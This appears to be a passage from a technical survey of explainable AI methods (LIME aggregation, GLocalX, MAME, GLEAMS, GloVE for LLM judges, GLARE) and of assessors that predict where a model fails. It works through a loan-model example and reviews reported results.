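Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. This conclusion depends on the claim that such models need not be less accurate. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin also says that simple and complex models often do not differ significantly in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features.

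An imperfect metamodel is wrong somewhere, but it can still be trusted for some uses. A risk manager who wants to know how a bank's model broadly sorts applicants can use "approve if high income" together with its measured error and a description of the two groups for which it fails. Anyone who can run the model f can also compare f(x) with the metamodel's output g(x) for a particular applicant x. If they differ, the metamodel does not explain that decision. This check addresses much of the concern about not knowing when the explanation is wrong, but it only covers outputs, and the metamodel can still reach the right output for the wrong reason.

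The objection about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose that all high-income applicants in the loan data live in the north of a city and all others live in the south. A tree that split on district would have the same fidelity as one that split on income, for every applicant, subgroup and held-out sample. A researcher could expose the mistake by changing only an applicant's district and running f again. Such queries can show which inputs affect the outputs, but not the steps inside f, as the earlier pair of loan programs with identical outputs illustrates. Outsiders who have only a list of past scores cannot run these queries.

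Rudin accepts that many of these methods produce useful summaries and proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. By that description, a metamodel with stated errors is legitimate evidence about how a model behaves, but it is not enough to tell a refused applicant why f refused the loan. Rudin would prefer to replace the model, which a bank can do with its own, but a regulator usually has to examine whatever model the bank is using. Where replacement is possible, a good metamodel can help Rudin's case. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* suggests that an expert may prefer to use a metamodel in place of the original if it predicts well enough.

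A model's supplier can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so a regulator should choose the test inputs independently.

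## Combining many single-case explanations into one account

A bank that explains each decision to the applicant soon has thousands of local explanations, which it could try to combine instead of fitting a separate global metamodel. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, call this approach "local-first". They assume that explanations should take the form of logical rules, that the boundary between a model's outputs is probably simple near any one case, and that similar cases have similar explanations, which a program can merge. They defend the second assumption by arguing that a model with complicated boundaries around all of its training cases has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the data that won't recur.

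### Averaging LIME's weights

The simplest way to combine LIME explanations is to average their weights. The table gives these weights for all eight kinds of loan applicant. As before, the proximity weight halves for each altered feature.

| Income | Debt | Existing customer | Applicants | Weight of high income | Weight of low debt | Weight of being a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Yes | 225 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
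| High | Low | No | 225 (like A) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| High | High | Yes | 25 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| High | High | No | 25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Low | Low | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Low | High | Yes | 25 (like B) | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Low | Low | No | 225 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Low | High | No | 225 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.13** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Income ranks last by a wide margin. Yet the two-leaf tree "approve if high income" matches f on 90% of applicants, and no rule that uses only debt or only customer status matches it on more than 75%.

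Income predicts the decision well because, in the dataset, 90% of high-income applicants have low debt and 90% of low-income applicants are not existing customers. LIME alters each feature independently, so its altered copies of an applicant lose most of this connection between income and the other features. They mainly show the effect of changing income alone, which differs between applicants. A high income turns a rejection into an approval for a non-customer with low debt, turns an approval into a rejection for a customer with high debt, and makes no difference for anyone else.

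These opposite effects cancel mostly within single explanations. For a customer with low debt, the copies that a high income would help (low debt, not a customer) have the same total weight as the copies it would hurt (high debt, a customer), so LIME gives income a weight of zero. This happens for half of the 1,000 applicants. The effects also partly cancel between applicants, because 450 of them have an income weight of +0.33 and 50 have −0.33. Ignoring the signs before averaging raises the average income weight only from 0.13 to 0.17.

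Neither ranking is uniquely correct. Changing only income would reverse f's decision for 500 of the 1,000 applicants. Changing only debt or only customer status would reverse the same number, so by this count the three features matter equally. A narrower neighbourhood brings LIME closer to that result. If the proximity weight is divided by ten for each altered feature, the average size of the income weight is 0.41, compared with 0.50 for each of the other two.

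A ranking of features doesn't predict a model's decisions. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) object that combining LIME's feature scores produces only a set of numbers, which cannot substitute for the source model. In *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) add that researchers can test a rule on new cases but have no agreed, objective way to check whether such scores are correct.

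The bank can get a prediction if it averages the constant terms of the LIME explanations as well as the weights. The result is

g = −0.07 + 0.13 (high income) + 0.50 (low debt) + 0.50 (existing customer)

If g above 0.5 counts as "approve", this formula matches f on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. Income has the smallest weight, but it decides every case in which debt and customer status point in opposite directions. Dropping it because it ranks last would reduce fidelity by at least 20 percentage points, since without it no cut-off matches f on more than 750 applicants.

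### Choosing a few cases to show

An average hides the differences between applicants, but nobody will read 1,000 separate explanations. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME, which chooses a small number of cases, B, whose explanations together show the features that matter most. SP stands for "submodular pick". It works as follows:

1. Run LIME on every case and put the sizes of the weights in an explanation matrix W, with one row per case and one column per feature.
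2. Give each feature j an importance, I_j = √(sum over cases i of W_ij).
3. Define the coverage of a set of cases as the sum of I_j over all features that have a non-zero weight in at least one of their explanations.
4. Repeatedly add the case that increases coverage the most, until there are B cases.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the greedy choice in step 4 always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that a case adds less when the chosen cases already show some of its features.

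For the loan model, debt and customer status each have an importance of √500, or 22.4, and income has an importance of √166.7, or 12.9. Applicant A's explanation has a non-zero weight for all three features, so it reaches the maximum coverage of 57.6 by itself. Further cases add nothing, so the program fills the rest of the budget arbitrarily and might never choose a case like B. The matrix contains only the sizes of the weights, so SP-LIME can't take into account that a high income counts in A's favour and against B.

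SP-LIME suits text better, because each explanation shows only a few of the thousands of words a classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on review data, to which they added ten artificial features that were associated with the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost equal accuracy on the validation data but a difference of at least five points on the test data. A simulated user saw the explanations of B cases, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with cases chosen by SP picked the better forest more often than any other combination. Its advantage over a random choice of cases was largest when the user saw only a few.

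The method needs an explanation for every case before it can choose any. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining each prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes, so a matrix of explanations for 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Images also can't share columns in the matrix, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another. The paper suggests comparing patches by features such as colour, but leaves this to later work.

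A reader can't reliably use the chosen explanations to predict the output for a new case. Each explanation is a linear model for one neighbourhood, and the reader has to guess which neighbourhood, if any, the new case belongs to. Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity doesn't imply global fidelity.

### Merging local rules

Rules such as anchors include the conditions under which they apply, so a program can compare and merge them. With a precision threshold of 0.95, there are only six different anchors across the 1,000 loan applicants.

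| Anchor | Applicants with this anchor | Applicants covered |
|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt: approve | 450 | 450 |
| Low income and not a customer: reject | 450 | 450 |
| Low debt and a customer: approve | 25 | 250 |
| High debt and not a customer: reject | 25 | 250 |
| Low income and a customer: approve | 25 | 50 |
| High income and high debt: reject | 25 | 50 |

Together these rules match f on every applicant. Income appears in the anchors of 950 applicants, while debt and customer status each appear in the anchors of 525. Counting conditions in anchors therefore ranks income first, but averaging LIME's weights ranks it last for the same decisions by the same model. The difference again comes from the inputs, since Anchors used the actual applicants and LIME used independently altered copies.

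Real models give far more rules, and the rules conflict. GLocalX, a method by Setzu and colleagues, merges them gradually. It starts with each local rule as a separate set. At each step, it looks for the two most similar sets, where similarity is the number of cases covered by both sets divided by the number covered by at least one. In the loan table, 225 applicants satisfy both "high income and low debt" and "low debt and a customer", and 475 satisfy at least one of these rules, so their similarity is 0.47.

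To merge two sets, GLocalX uses one operation for rules that agree on an output and another for rules that conflict:

- *Join* replaces agreeing rules with a more general one. It widens the range of each feature that both rules mention and drops any feature that only one mentions. For example, "aged 50 or over and an office clerk: deny" and "aged 40 or over: deny" become "aged 40 or over: deny".
- *Cut* keeps the rule with the higher fidelity and narrows the ranges in the other, to reduce the overlap.

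Merging the two similar loan rules gives "low debt: approve", which is right for only 475 of the 700 applicants it covers. GLocalX therefore scores each merger with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules, and keeps the merged set only if the score is no worse. Otherwise it tries the next most similar pair, and stops when no merger meets this condition.

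Cutting can remove too much. In the paper's example, one rule denies loans of 10,000 or more to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and a weaker rule approves loans of more than 8,000 for managers aged 20 or over. After the cut, the weaker rule applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who want to borrow between 8,000 and 10,000. It no longer covers a 30-year-old manager who wants to borrow 12,000, even though the rule about unemployed people never applied to managers.

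Finally, GLocalX discards rules with low fidelity. If several of the remaining rules apply to a new case, the most accurate one determines the output, and if none applies, the case gets the majority output. Unlike the cases chosen by SP-LIME, the final set of rules predicts an output for every input, so researchers can measure its fidelity. They can also use it to explain single decisions, though Setzu and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for this than the original local rule.

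GLocalX was tested on local rules from LORE, which fits a small decision tree to perturbations of one input. The table compares the result with a tree at most four levels deep, fitted directly to the source model's outputs, and with the full set of local rules. The number of rules is in brackets.

| Dataset | Source model | GLocalX | Small tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.880 |
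| Income | Random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.876 |
| Income | Support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.854 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.627 |
| Reoffending | Random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.658 |
| Reoffending | Support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.696 |
| Tax fraud | Random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.794 |
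| German credit | Random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.766 |

Merging helps, since GLocalX has higher fidelity than the unmerged rules in every row. On the reoffending data, the 1,515 local rules together match the random forest on only 66% of cases, presumably because many of them give wrong outputs for cases they were not built to explain. GLocalX has higher fidelity than the small tree in four rows and lower in four, so building a metamodel from local explanations did not make it more faithful than fitting one directly. GLocalX produced fewer rules, but Setzu and colleagues had set its limit below the size of the smallest competitor.

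Some of the figures may also be weak evidence about the explanations. For the support vector machine on the income data, the small tree and the full set of local rules both have a fidelity of 0.854. They would match like this if both gave almost everyone the same output. In that case, GLocalX's 0.865 would be hardly better than a constant guess.

Of the six rules that GLocalX produced for the forest on the reoffending data, three only add conditions to another rule with the same output, so they can matter only when rules conflict. As printed, the rules label men under 45 with four or more prior offences "non-recidivous". But the paper reports that people the rules class as recidivous have 9.89 prior offences on average, compared with 2.75 for the others, so the two labels may have been swapped.

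Alkhatib and colleagues compared GLocalX with Anchors and their own method, CEGA, on 20 datasets. GLocalX had significantly lower fidelity than both but produced significantly fewer rules than Anchors. The comparison may favour CEGA because they designed it, though they tried ten settings of GLocalX's main parameter and reported the best.

CEGA looks for conditions that often appear together with an output in local explanations. An ordinary rule predicts an output from certain features, but CEGA's "characteristic" rules describe the features to expect among cases with a certain output. In the loan data, 95% of approved applicants have low debt, so low debt is highly characteristic of approval. But f approves only 68% of applicants with low debt, so "if debt is low, approve" is a poor ordinary rule. A reader who confuses the two kinds of rule will overestimate a low-debt applicant's chances.

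### Accounts with several levels

A bank may want explanations for single applicants, for groups and for the whole dataset that fit together. MAME, which Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, arranges them in a tree. The leaves are ordinary LIME explanations, the root is a single explanation for all cases, and the levels between them explain groups. Let θ_i be the list of weights that explains case i, and let L_i(θ_i) be LIME's weighted squared error around that case. MAME minimises

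sum over cases i of [L_i(θ_i) + α_i · (total size of the weights in θ_i)] + β · (sum over pairs i, j of w_ij · ‖θ_i − θ_j‖)

The α term keeps explanations short. The β term penalises differences between explanations, and a user can set w_ij high for pairs of cases that should have similar explanations. When β is zero, every case has its own LIME explanation. As β increases, explanations merge until one remains. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the explanations of linked cases never move further apart as β increases, so cases that merge at one level stay together at higher levels.

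Clustering finished LIME explanations also gives a tree, but the procedure does not make a group's explanation match the source model, whereas MAME keeps the error terms L_i throughout. In data on 2,500 oil wells, MAME found two groups of pumps of the same type. Experts noted that the groups came from different manufacturers, which accounted for some differences in behaviour.

With the halving weights and no α term, the root for the loan data would be

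g = −0.06 + 0.13 (high income) + 0.49 (low debt) + 0.49 (existing customer)

This is almost the same as the averaged LIME formula, and it also has a fidelity of 95%. A level with separate groups for high and low incomes would do better. The high-income group would have weights of 0.67 for low debt and 0.33 for being a customer, and the low-income group would have the reverse. Together, the two formulas match f on all 1,000 applicants. But the high-income formula gives some weight to customer status, which doesn't affect decisions about high-income applicants, so the explanation describes the reasons for those decisions wrongly despite its perfect fidelity.

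To explain a new case, MAME uses the explanation of the closest training case. This is quick, but it can fail at a sharp boundary. If the training data contained nobody exactly like applicant A, the closest cases would include low-income applicants with low debt, whose explanations have different weights.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) starts from the global level instead. It runs f on points spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. It then splits this space into box-shaped cells and fits a linear model in each, stopping when the linear model reproduces 95% of the variation in f within the cell or too few points remain. The weights in a cell are the local explanation for every input inside it. A reader can see exactly where an explanation applies, which LIME doesn't show, and can estimate the effect of changing one feature without running f again.

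GLEAMS measures a feature's global importance by averaging the size of its weight across all cells, in proportion to their volume. It ignores signs because a feature that raises the output in some cells and lowers it in others could otherwise seem unimportant. But this average can still miss a feature. Suppose a lender's score depends only on debt when income is above a threshold, and only on how long the applicant has been a customer when income is below it. GLEAMS could split at the threshold and fit both cells perfectly. Income would then have zero weight in both cells, and so zero importance, although it determines which cell applies. A reader would have to look at the splits to see that income matters.

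GLEAMS works only with continuous features, so it can't be applied to the yes/no loan model. Volume is also a poor measure of how many people a cell contains, because large parts of the space may be empty. Visani and colleagues used a rank correlation to test whether features with larger weights had larger effects on the output. For a neural network that rated wine, the correlation within cells was 0.77 for GLEAMS and 0.51 for LIME. For a network that predicted house prices, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.63 for LIME. They attribute GLEAMS's poor result to the larger number of features in the housing data, and expect running f on more points to help.

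### Rules for language models that judge text

All of these methods need a fixed list of features, which text doesn't provide. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use short phrases, called concepts, as features instead. Their source models are "judges", language models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. An algorithm called CLoVE explains each verdict:

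1. A separate language model suggests concepts in favour of each possible verdict.
2. LIME finds the words in the prompt that most support each verdict.
3. Another language model call removes any concept that these words don't support.

The result takes the form "because ... despite ...". For instance, one judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. According to CLoVE, the judge did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

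A second algorithm, GloVE, combines these explanations into rules. It builds a graph in which each concept is a point and arrows connect supporting concepts to opposing concepts in the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts that support the same verdict, and a language model proposes common labels for each group. A tool called FactReasoner estimates which concepts imply each label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply, replaces those concepts with it, and repeats the process. The arrows carry over to the new labels, so the final graph can be read as rules of the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂, ...".

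GloVE applies such a rule only when a prompt contains u and at least one of the opposing concepts. A rule like "harmful if there is a request to make a weapon, despite a video game context" therefore doesn't cover a plain request to make a weapon. The plain request seems the clearer case, but another rule would have to cover it.

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on seven datasets for detecting harmful content, with two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The baseline was GELPE, an earlier method that finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows the share of verdicts that each explanation matched.

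| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

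For Granite Guardian, GloVE had higher fidelity than the comparison method on six of the seven datasets and tied on BeaverTails. Its average fidelity was 0.85, against 0.52 for the comparison method. For LlamaGuard, GloVE had lower fidelity on five datasets, tied on BeaverTails and had higher fidelity only on SafeRLHF. Its average was 0.78, against 0.80 for the comparison method.

GELPE's match rates with LlamaGuard overstate how well it reproduces the model's verdicts. On XSTest, it matched 63% of verdicts, but its F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. GELPE probably gave the positive verdict so rarely that it was close to a constant guess. On OpenAIMod, the F1 scores were 0.28 for GELPE and 0.67 for GloVE. Both methods' very high figures on AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests may be just as uninformative, because these datasets consist largely of harmful requests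 and labelling every request harmful might do nearly as well.

The method depends heavily on FactReasoner to check its labels. Without FactReasoner, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 0.99 to zero on SimpleSafetyTests, and fidelity to LlamaGuard fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF. On OpenAIMod, however, removing it raised fidelity to LlamaGuard from 0.56 to 0.73, although the F1 score dropped to zero.

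Gajcin and colleagues also count the robustness of GloVE's rules to rewording as a strength. When they added unrelated text before and after the OpenAIMod prompts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This robustness is a weakness in an explanation, because the rules no longer describe how Granite Guardian behaves on the altered prompts, though they may classify those prompts better than it does. The rules are also hard to use, since people who read them predicted Granite Guardian's verdicts hardly better than people who read GELPE's.

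### Asking questions of stored explanations

Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) keep the local explanations separate and let users ask questions about them. They argue that a faithful global explanation of an image classifier could contain thousands of rules, while users usually want answers to specific questions. Their system, GLARE, stores explanations of a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Each explanation records which objects in an image were enough for the network's label. A user might ask what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model translates the question into an SQL database query, and GLARE returns the answer with example images.

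The language model learned from 50,000 artificial question-query pairs built from 24 templates. On 500 new questions of the same kinds, its queries returned the right result 95.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a program that used hand-written text patterns. The model's accuracy was 89.6% on a database with different objects and scenes, and 79.6% when the researchers added spelling mistakes.

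The model did much worse on unfamiliar questions, answering 35.0% of 300 correctly. It got 45.1% right when only the phrasing was new and 19.5% when the question needed a kind of query missing from its training. Yet 99.3% of its queries ran without an error, because the model tends to fall back on the closest template from its training. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but it is risky for users, who may get a correct statistic for a different question with nothing to indicate the mistake.

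GLARE can count and compare the cases in its database, but it doesn't predict what the network will do with a new image. Its test scores measure only whether a query returned the right records. If a bank built such a system for its loan model and asked which feature mattered most, a perfect query would return income if the database stored anchors, but would rank income last if it stored LIME weights.

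## Modelling where a model is right and wrong

A surrogate copies the source model's outputs, right and wrong alike, so it can't tell a bank when to distrust its loan model. For that, the bank needs a metamodel that predicts whether f will be right. The procedure is:

1. Run f on cases that engineers did not use to train it, and mark each output right or wrong.
2. Describe each case by features a person can read.
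3. Fit a decision tree, a regression or another predictor to the marks.
4. Test the predictor on further cases that neither model has seen.

Fitting the metamodel requires the true answers, but the finished metamodel has to work without them. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out that if the true answer were available, nobody would need to run the source model.

### The loan model's mistakes

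Suppose the bank lends to all 1,000 applicants as an experiment, so that it also learns which of the applicants rejected by f would have repaid. It finds that f is right about 920 applicants and wrong about 80. f approves all 50 low-income existing customers, and 40 of its mistakes are among them.

| Group | Applicants | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, existing customer | 50 | 40 | 80% |
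| Low income, not a customer | 450 | 19 | 4.2% |
| High income, existing customer | 250 | 11 | 4.4% |
| High income, not a customer | 250 | 10 | 4.0% |

The rule "low income and existing customer" picks out a group in which the model is wrong for 80% of applicants, compared with 4.2% (40 of 950) of everyone else. Either condition alone gives a much lower error rate, 11.8% for all low-income applicants and 17% for all existing customers.

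A program that grows trees greedily can find this rule. Splitting on customer status reduces the Gini impurity of the right/wrong marks by 0.007, compared with 0.003 for income. The error tree therefore splits on customer status first and then on income, whereas the tree fitted to the model's decisions split on income first. The feature that best predicts f's decisions can differ from the one that best predicts whether f is right.

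A logistic regression can obscure the same pattern if it has separate effects for income and customer status but no term for their combination. It gives the failing group an error rate of 62% instead of 80%, and high-income non-customers a rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the true figure.

Accuracy is a poor score for an error tree because f is usually right. Predicting "wrong" for the 50 low-income customers and "right" for everyone else is correct for 950 applicants, but always predicting "right" is correct for 920. A more informative score is AUROC, the chance that a random mistake gets a higher risk score than a random correct decision, with ties counting as half. The error tree scores 0.74 and the constant guess 0.5. But the tree gives everyone in the failing group the same risk, so it can't separate the 10 correct decisions from the 40 mistakes.

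The bank could send these 50 applications to a loan officer. It could instead reject them all, which would cut total mistakes from 80 to 50 but turn away 10 people who would have repaid.

The rule locates half of the mistakes but doesn't explain them. The model approves these applicants because they are existing customers, which could lead to bad loans for several reasons. The training data might come from years when such customers did repay. A large local employer might have closed, which none of the three features records. Or the bank's accounts system might wrongly mark repaid loans as unpaid for customers with older accounts, in which case many of the apparent mistakes are correct approvals. The error tree would be the same in all three cases, but the bank would need to retrain the model in the first, collect another feature in the second and correct its records in the third.

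### Searching many groups

A rule can require each yes/no feature to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so three features allow 27 possible rules and 20 features allow about 3.5 billion. A search through that many rules will find some groups with high error rates by chance.

For example, suppose f is wrong about 8% of cases at random. A group of ten cases then has a 0.6% chance of containing four or more mistakes, so a search through 1,000 separate groups would find about six with an apparent error rate of at least 40%. On new cases, their error rates would fall back to around 8%. Luck can't plausibly explain 40 mistakes among 50 loan applicants, but the bank should still measure this group's error rate again on new applicants, because the search selected the group for its high error rate.

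### Assessors

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced a general form of this kind of metamodel, called an assessor. It estimates the probability of a result, given a system and a task:

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π describes the system, μ describes the task, R is the system's score on that task, and r is a possible value of that score. For the loan model, R̂(wrong | f, low-income existing customer) would be 0.8. The paper's title refers to how an assessor learns from test results, which evaluators usually just average. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose that every deployed AI system have its own assessor.

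Because π is an input, one assessor can cover many systems. π is unnecessary when an assessor covers only one system, and *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the scores of language models, defines an assessor as a function from a task to a probability of success.

An assessor can save money as well as prevent mistakes. *100 instances is all you need* describes earlier work in which a small model predicted where much larger language models would fail, so users could reject almost half of the inputs that would have led to failures before running the larger model.

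Asking the system itself to predict its success takes fewer resources. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites a study of more than 100 tasks in which external assessors predicted success better than the language models' own confidence did.

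Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. When a well-calibrated assessor gives cases an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. An assessor can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, if a model is wrong about 8% of loan applicants, an assessor that gives every applicant an 8% risk of error is perfectly calibrated for the dataset as a whole but has an AUROC of 0.5.

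### How ability-and-difficulty models differ

A plain assessor can use any pattern that predicts success. Ability-and-difficulty models assume that success depends on how far a system's ability exceeds the difficulty of the task. They come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(a − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

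Here a is the system's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. A system with an ability of 4 succeeds on 88% of tasks with a difficulty of 2 and on 27% of tasks with a difficulty of 5. Its average score is 82% on a test with nine of the easier tasks for every harder one, but 57% on a test with equal numbers of each, even though its ability is the same.

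In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the coefficients of a plain assessor can't be read as abilities. Even in a logistic regression, they depend on the mix of tasks in the test data. A flexible assessor might also predict success on easy and hard tasks but failure on those in between, which is not how an ability normally works.

The classic models estimate a task's difficulty from the results of systems that have attempted it, so they can't predict success on a new task. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how difficult tasks are for coding agents (language models that edit and test software). It uses features that a language model extracts from the problem statement, the code, the tests and the correct solution. It also splits an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold, the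 surrounding program that lets the model use tools. A benchmark designer can use this method to estimate how hard a new task is before any agent tries it, but a user with an unsolved problem would have to do without the features from the solution.

### Predicting language models' success from task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single difficulty with 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences, and "volume", which is high when a question bundles many small steps. Written guidelines define levels from 0 to 5 and above for each demand. The language model GPT-4o used these guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions.

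A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To test logical reasoning at level 3, for example, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that demand level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else. Otherwise, a higher demand of another kind might cause a failure. Each model's profile depends only on its own results, whereas in the classic models, adding or removing systems can change the estimates.

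Profiles like these can explain a failure as well as predict it. In one of the paper's examples, a system has four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The predicted result is failure because the second ability is too low, but this prediction depends on how the abilities are combined. The Rasch formula gives a chance of success for each ability: 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their arithmetic mean is 67%, which would suggest success, while multiplying them gives 7%. Multiplication assumes that a strength in one ability can't make up for a weakness in another.

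Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each language model to predict its success on individual questions. The inputs were the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The main assessor was a random forest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also tested simpler assessors in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper. The table shows their average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

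| Questions used for testing | Random forest, 19 features | Logistic regression, 19 features | Random forest, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

On new tasks, the demand-based forest did better than an assessor that used the words of the question (AUROC 0.74) and a fine-tuned language model (0.79). Although the forest's inputs are readable, the way it combines them is not. Logistic regression is easier to read, but its AUROC is about 0.03 to 0.04 lower. A fixed formula that averages the gaps between abilities and demands reached 0.76. It needs no training beyond the ability estimates, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated.

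The three features in the table's last column are volume, how unusual the question is and how hard its answer is to guess. None of these is a cognitive ability or a kind of knowledge, yet they account for much of the predictive power on familiar tasks. An assessor can therefore predict success fairly well from the form of a benchmark's questions, so a high AUROC doesn't prove that the predictions depend on the named abilities.

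Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this research, reports "~88% accuracy" for predictions about how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure may be an AUROC, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones.

To estimate an ability, the tasks also have to vary enough in how much of it they require. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 test items on eight dimensions. All of them required language, but 97% only at level 1 or 2. Nearly all of these items would be easy for two systems with language abilities of 4 and 6, so the results could hardly distinguish them. The paper itself raises the question of whether its method can estimate such abilities correctly.

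### Ability profiles of groups of agents

Tešić and colleagues applied the idea to Melting Pot, a contest for AI agents in simulated social situations. Each submission controlled some of the agents in 51 scenarios that its designers had not seen. The organisers had marked which of 16 cooperative demands, such as reciprocity or following conventions, were present in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the seven demands associated with lower scores.

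For each submission they fitted a "measurement layout", a statistical model with an ability θ_j for each demand j and a base chance ρ:

expected score = product over the seven demands of (θ_j if demand j is present, ρ if it is absent)

Suppose an entry has a base chance, ρ, of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5 for forgiveness. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or 0.27, in a scenario that demands only forgiveness, and 0.9⁷, or 0.48, in a scenario with none of the demands. The formula therefore gives ρ⁷ as the chance of success when no demands are present, although the paper describes ρ itself as that chance. This makes ρ more useful for comparing entries than as a success rate.

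Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had more ability in reciprocity and following conventions. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written strategies for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit, which the contest's average scores could not have shown.

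They compared the measurement layouts' predictions with those of three plain assessors, including a linear regression. Both approaches beat a constant guess for most submissions but predicted poorly for several. The profiles cover only submissions whose layout had an R² above 0.25.

This test was also easier than it might appear. For most entries, the data were 816 average scores, 16 from each scenario, which the researchers split into 653 for fitting and 163 for testing. Neither number is a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have contributed to both sets, and a random split would put nearly all of them in both. The results therefore mostly show how well the layouts predict further episodes of scenarios already used for fitting, rather than episodes of new scenarios.

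### Predicting failure from inside the model

An assessor can also use the source model's activations as features. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, studied a network that outlines tumours on medical scans. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with an expert's. They extracted 9,216 readings, which they call concepts, from six layers of the network and trained a classifier to predict failure from these concepts. Some concepts matched anatomical regions, and two radiologists agreed with the labels for a sample of these.

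Failures had fewer and weaker active concepts than successes. The classifier, trained on one collection of prostate scans and tested on 158 scans from another, had an AUROC of 0.74. Four methods based on the network's confidence in its own output scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is close to guessing.

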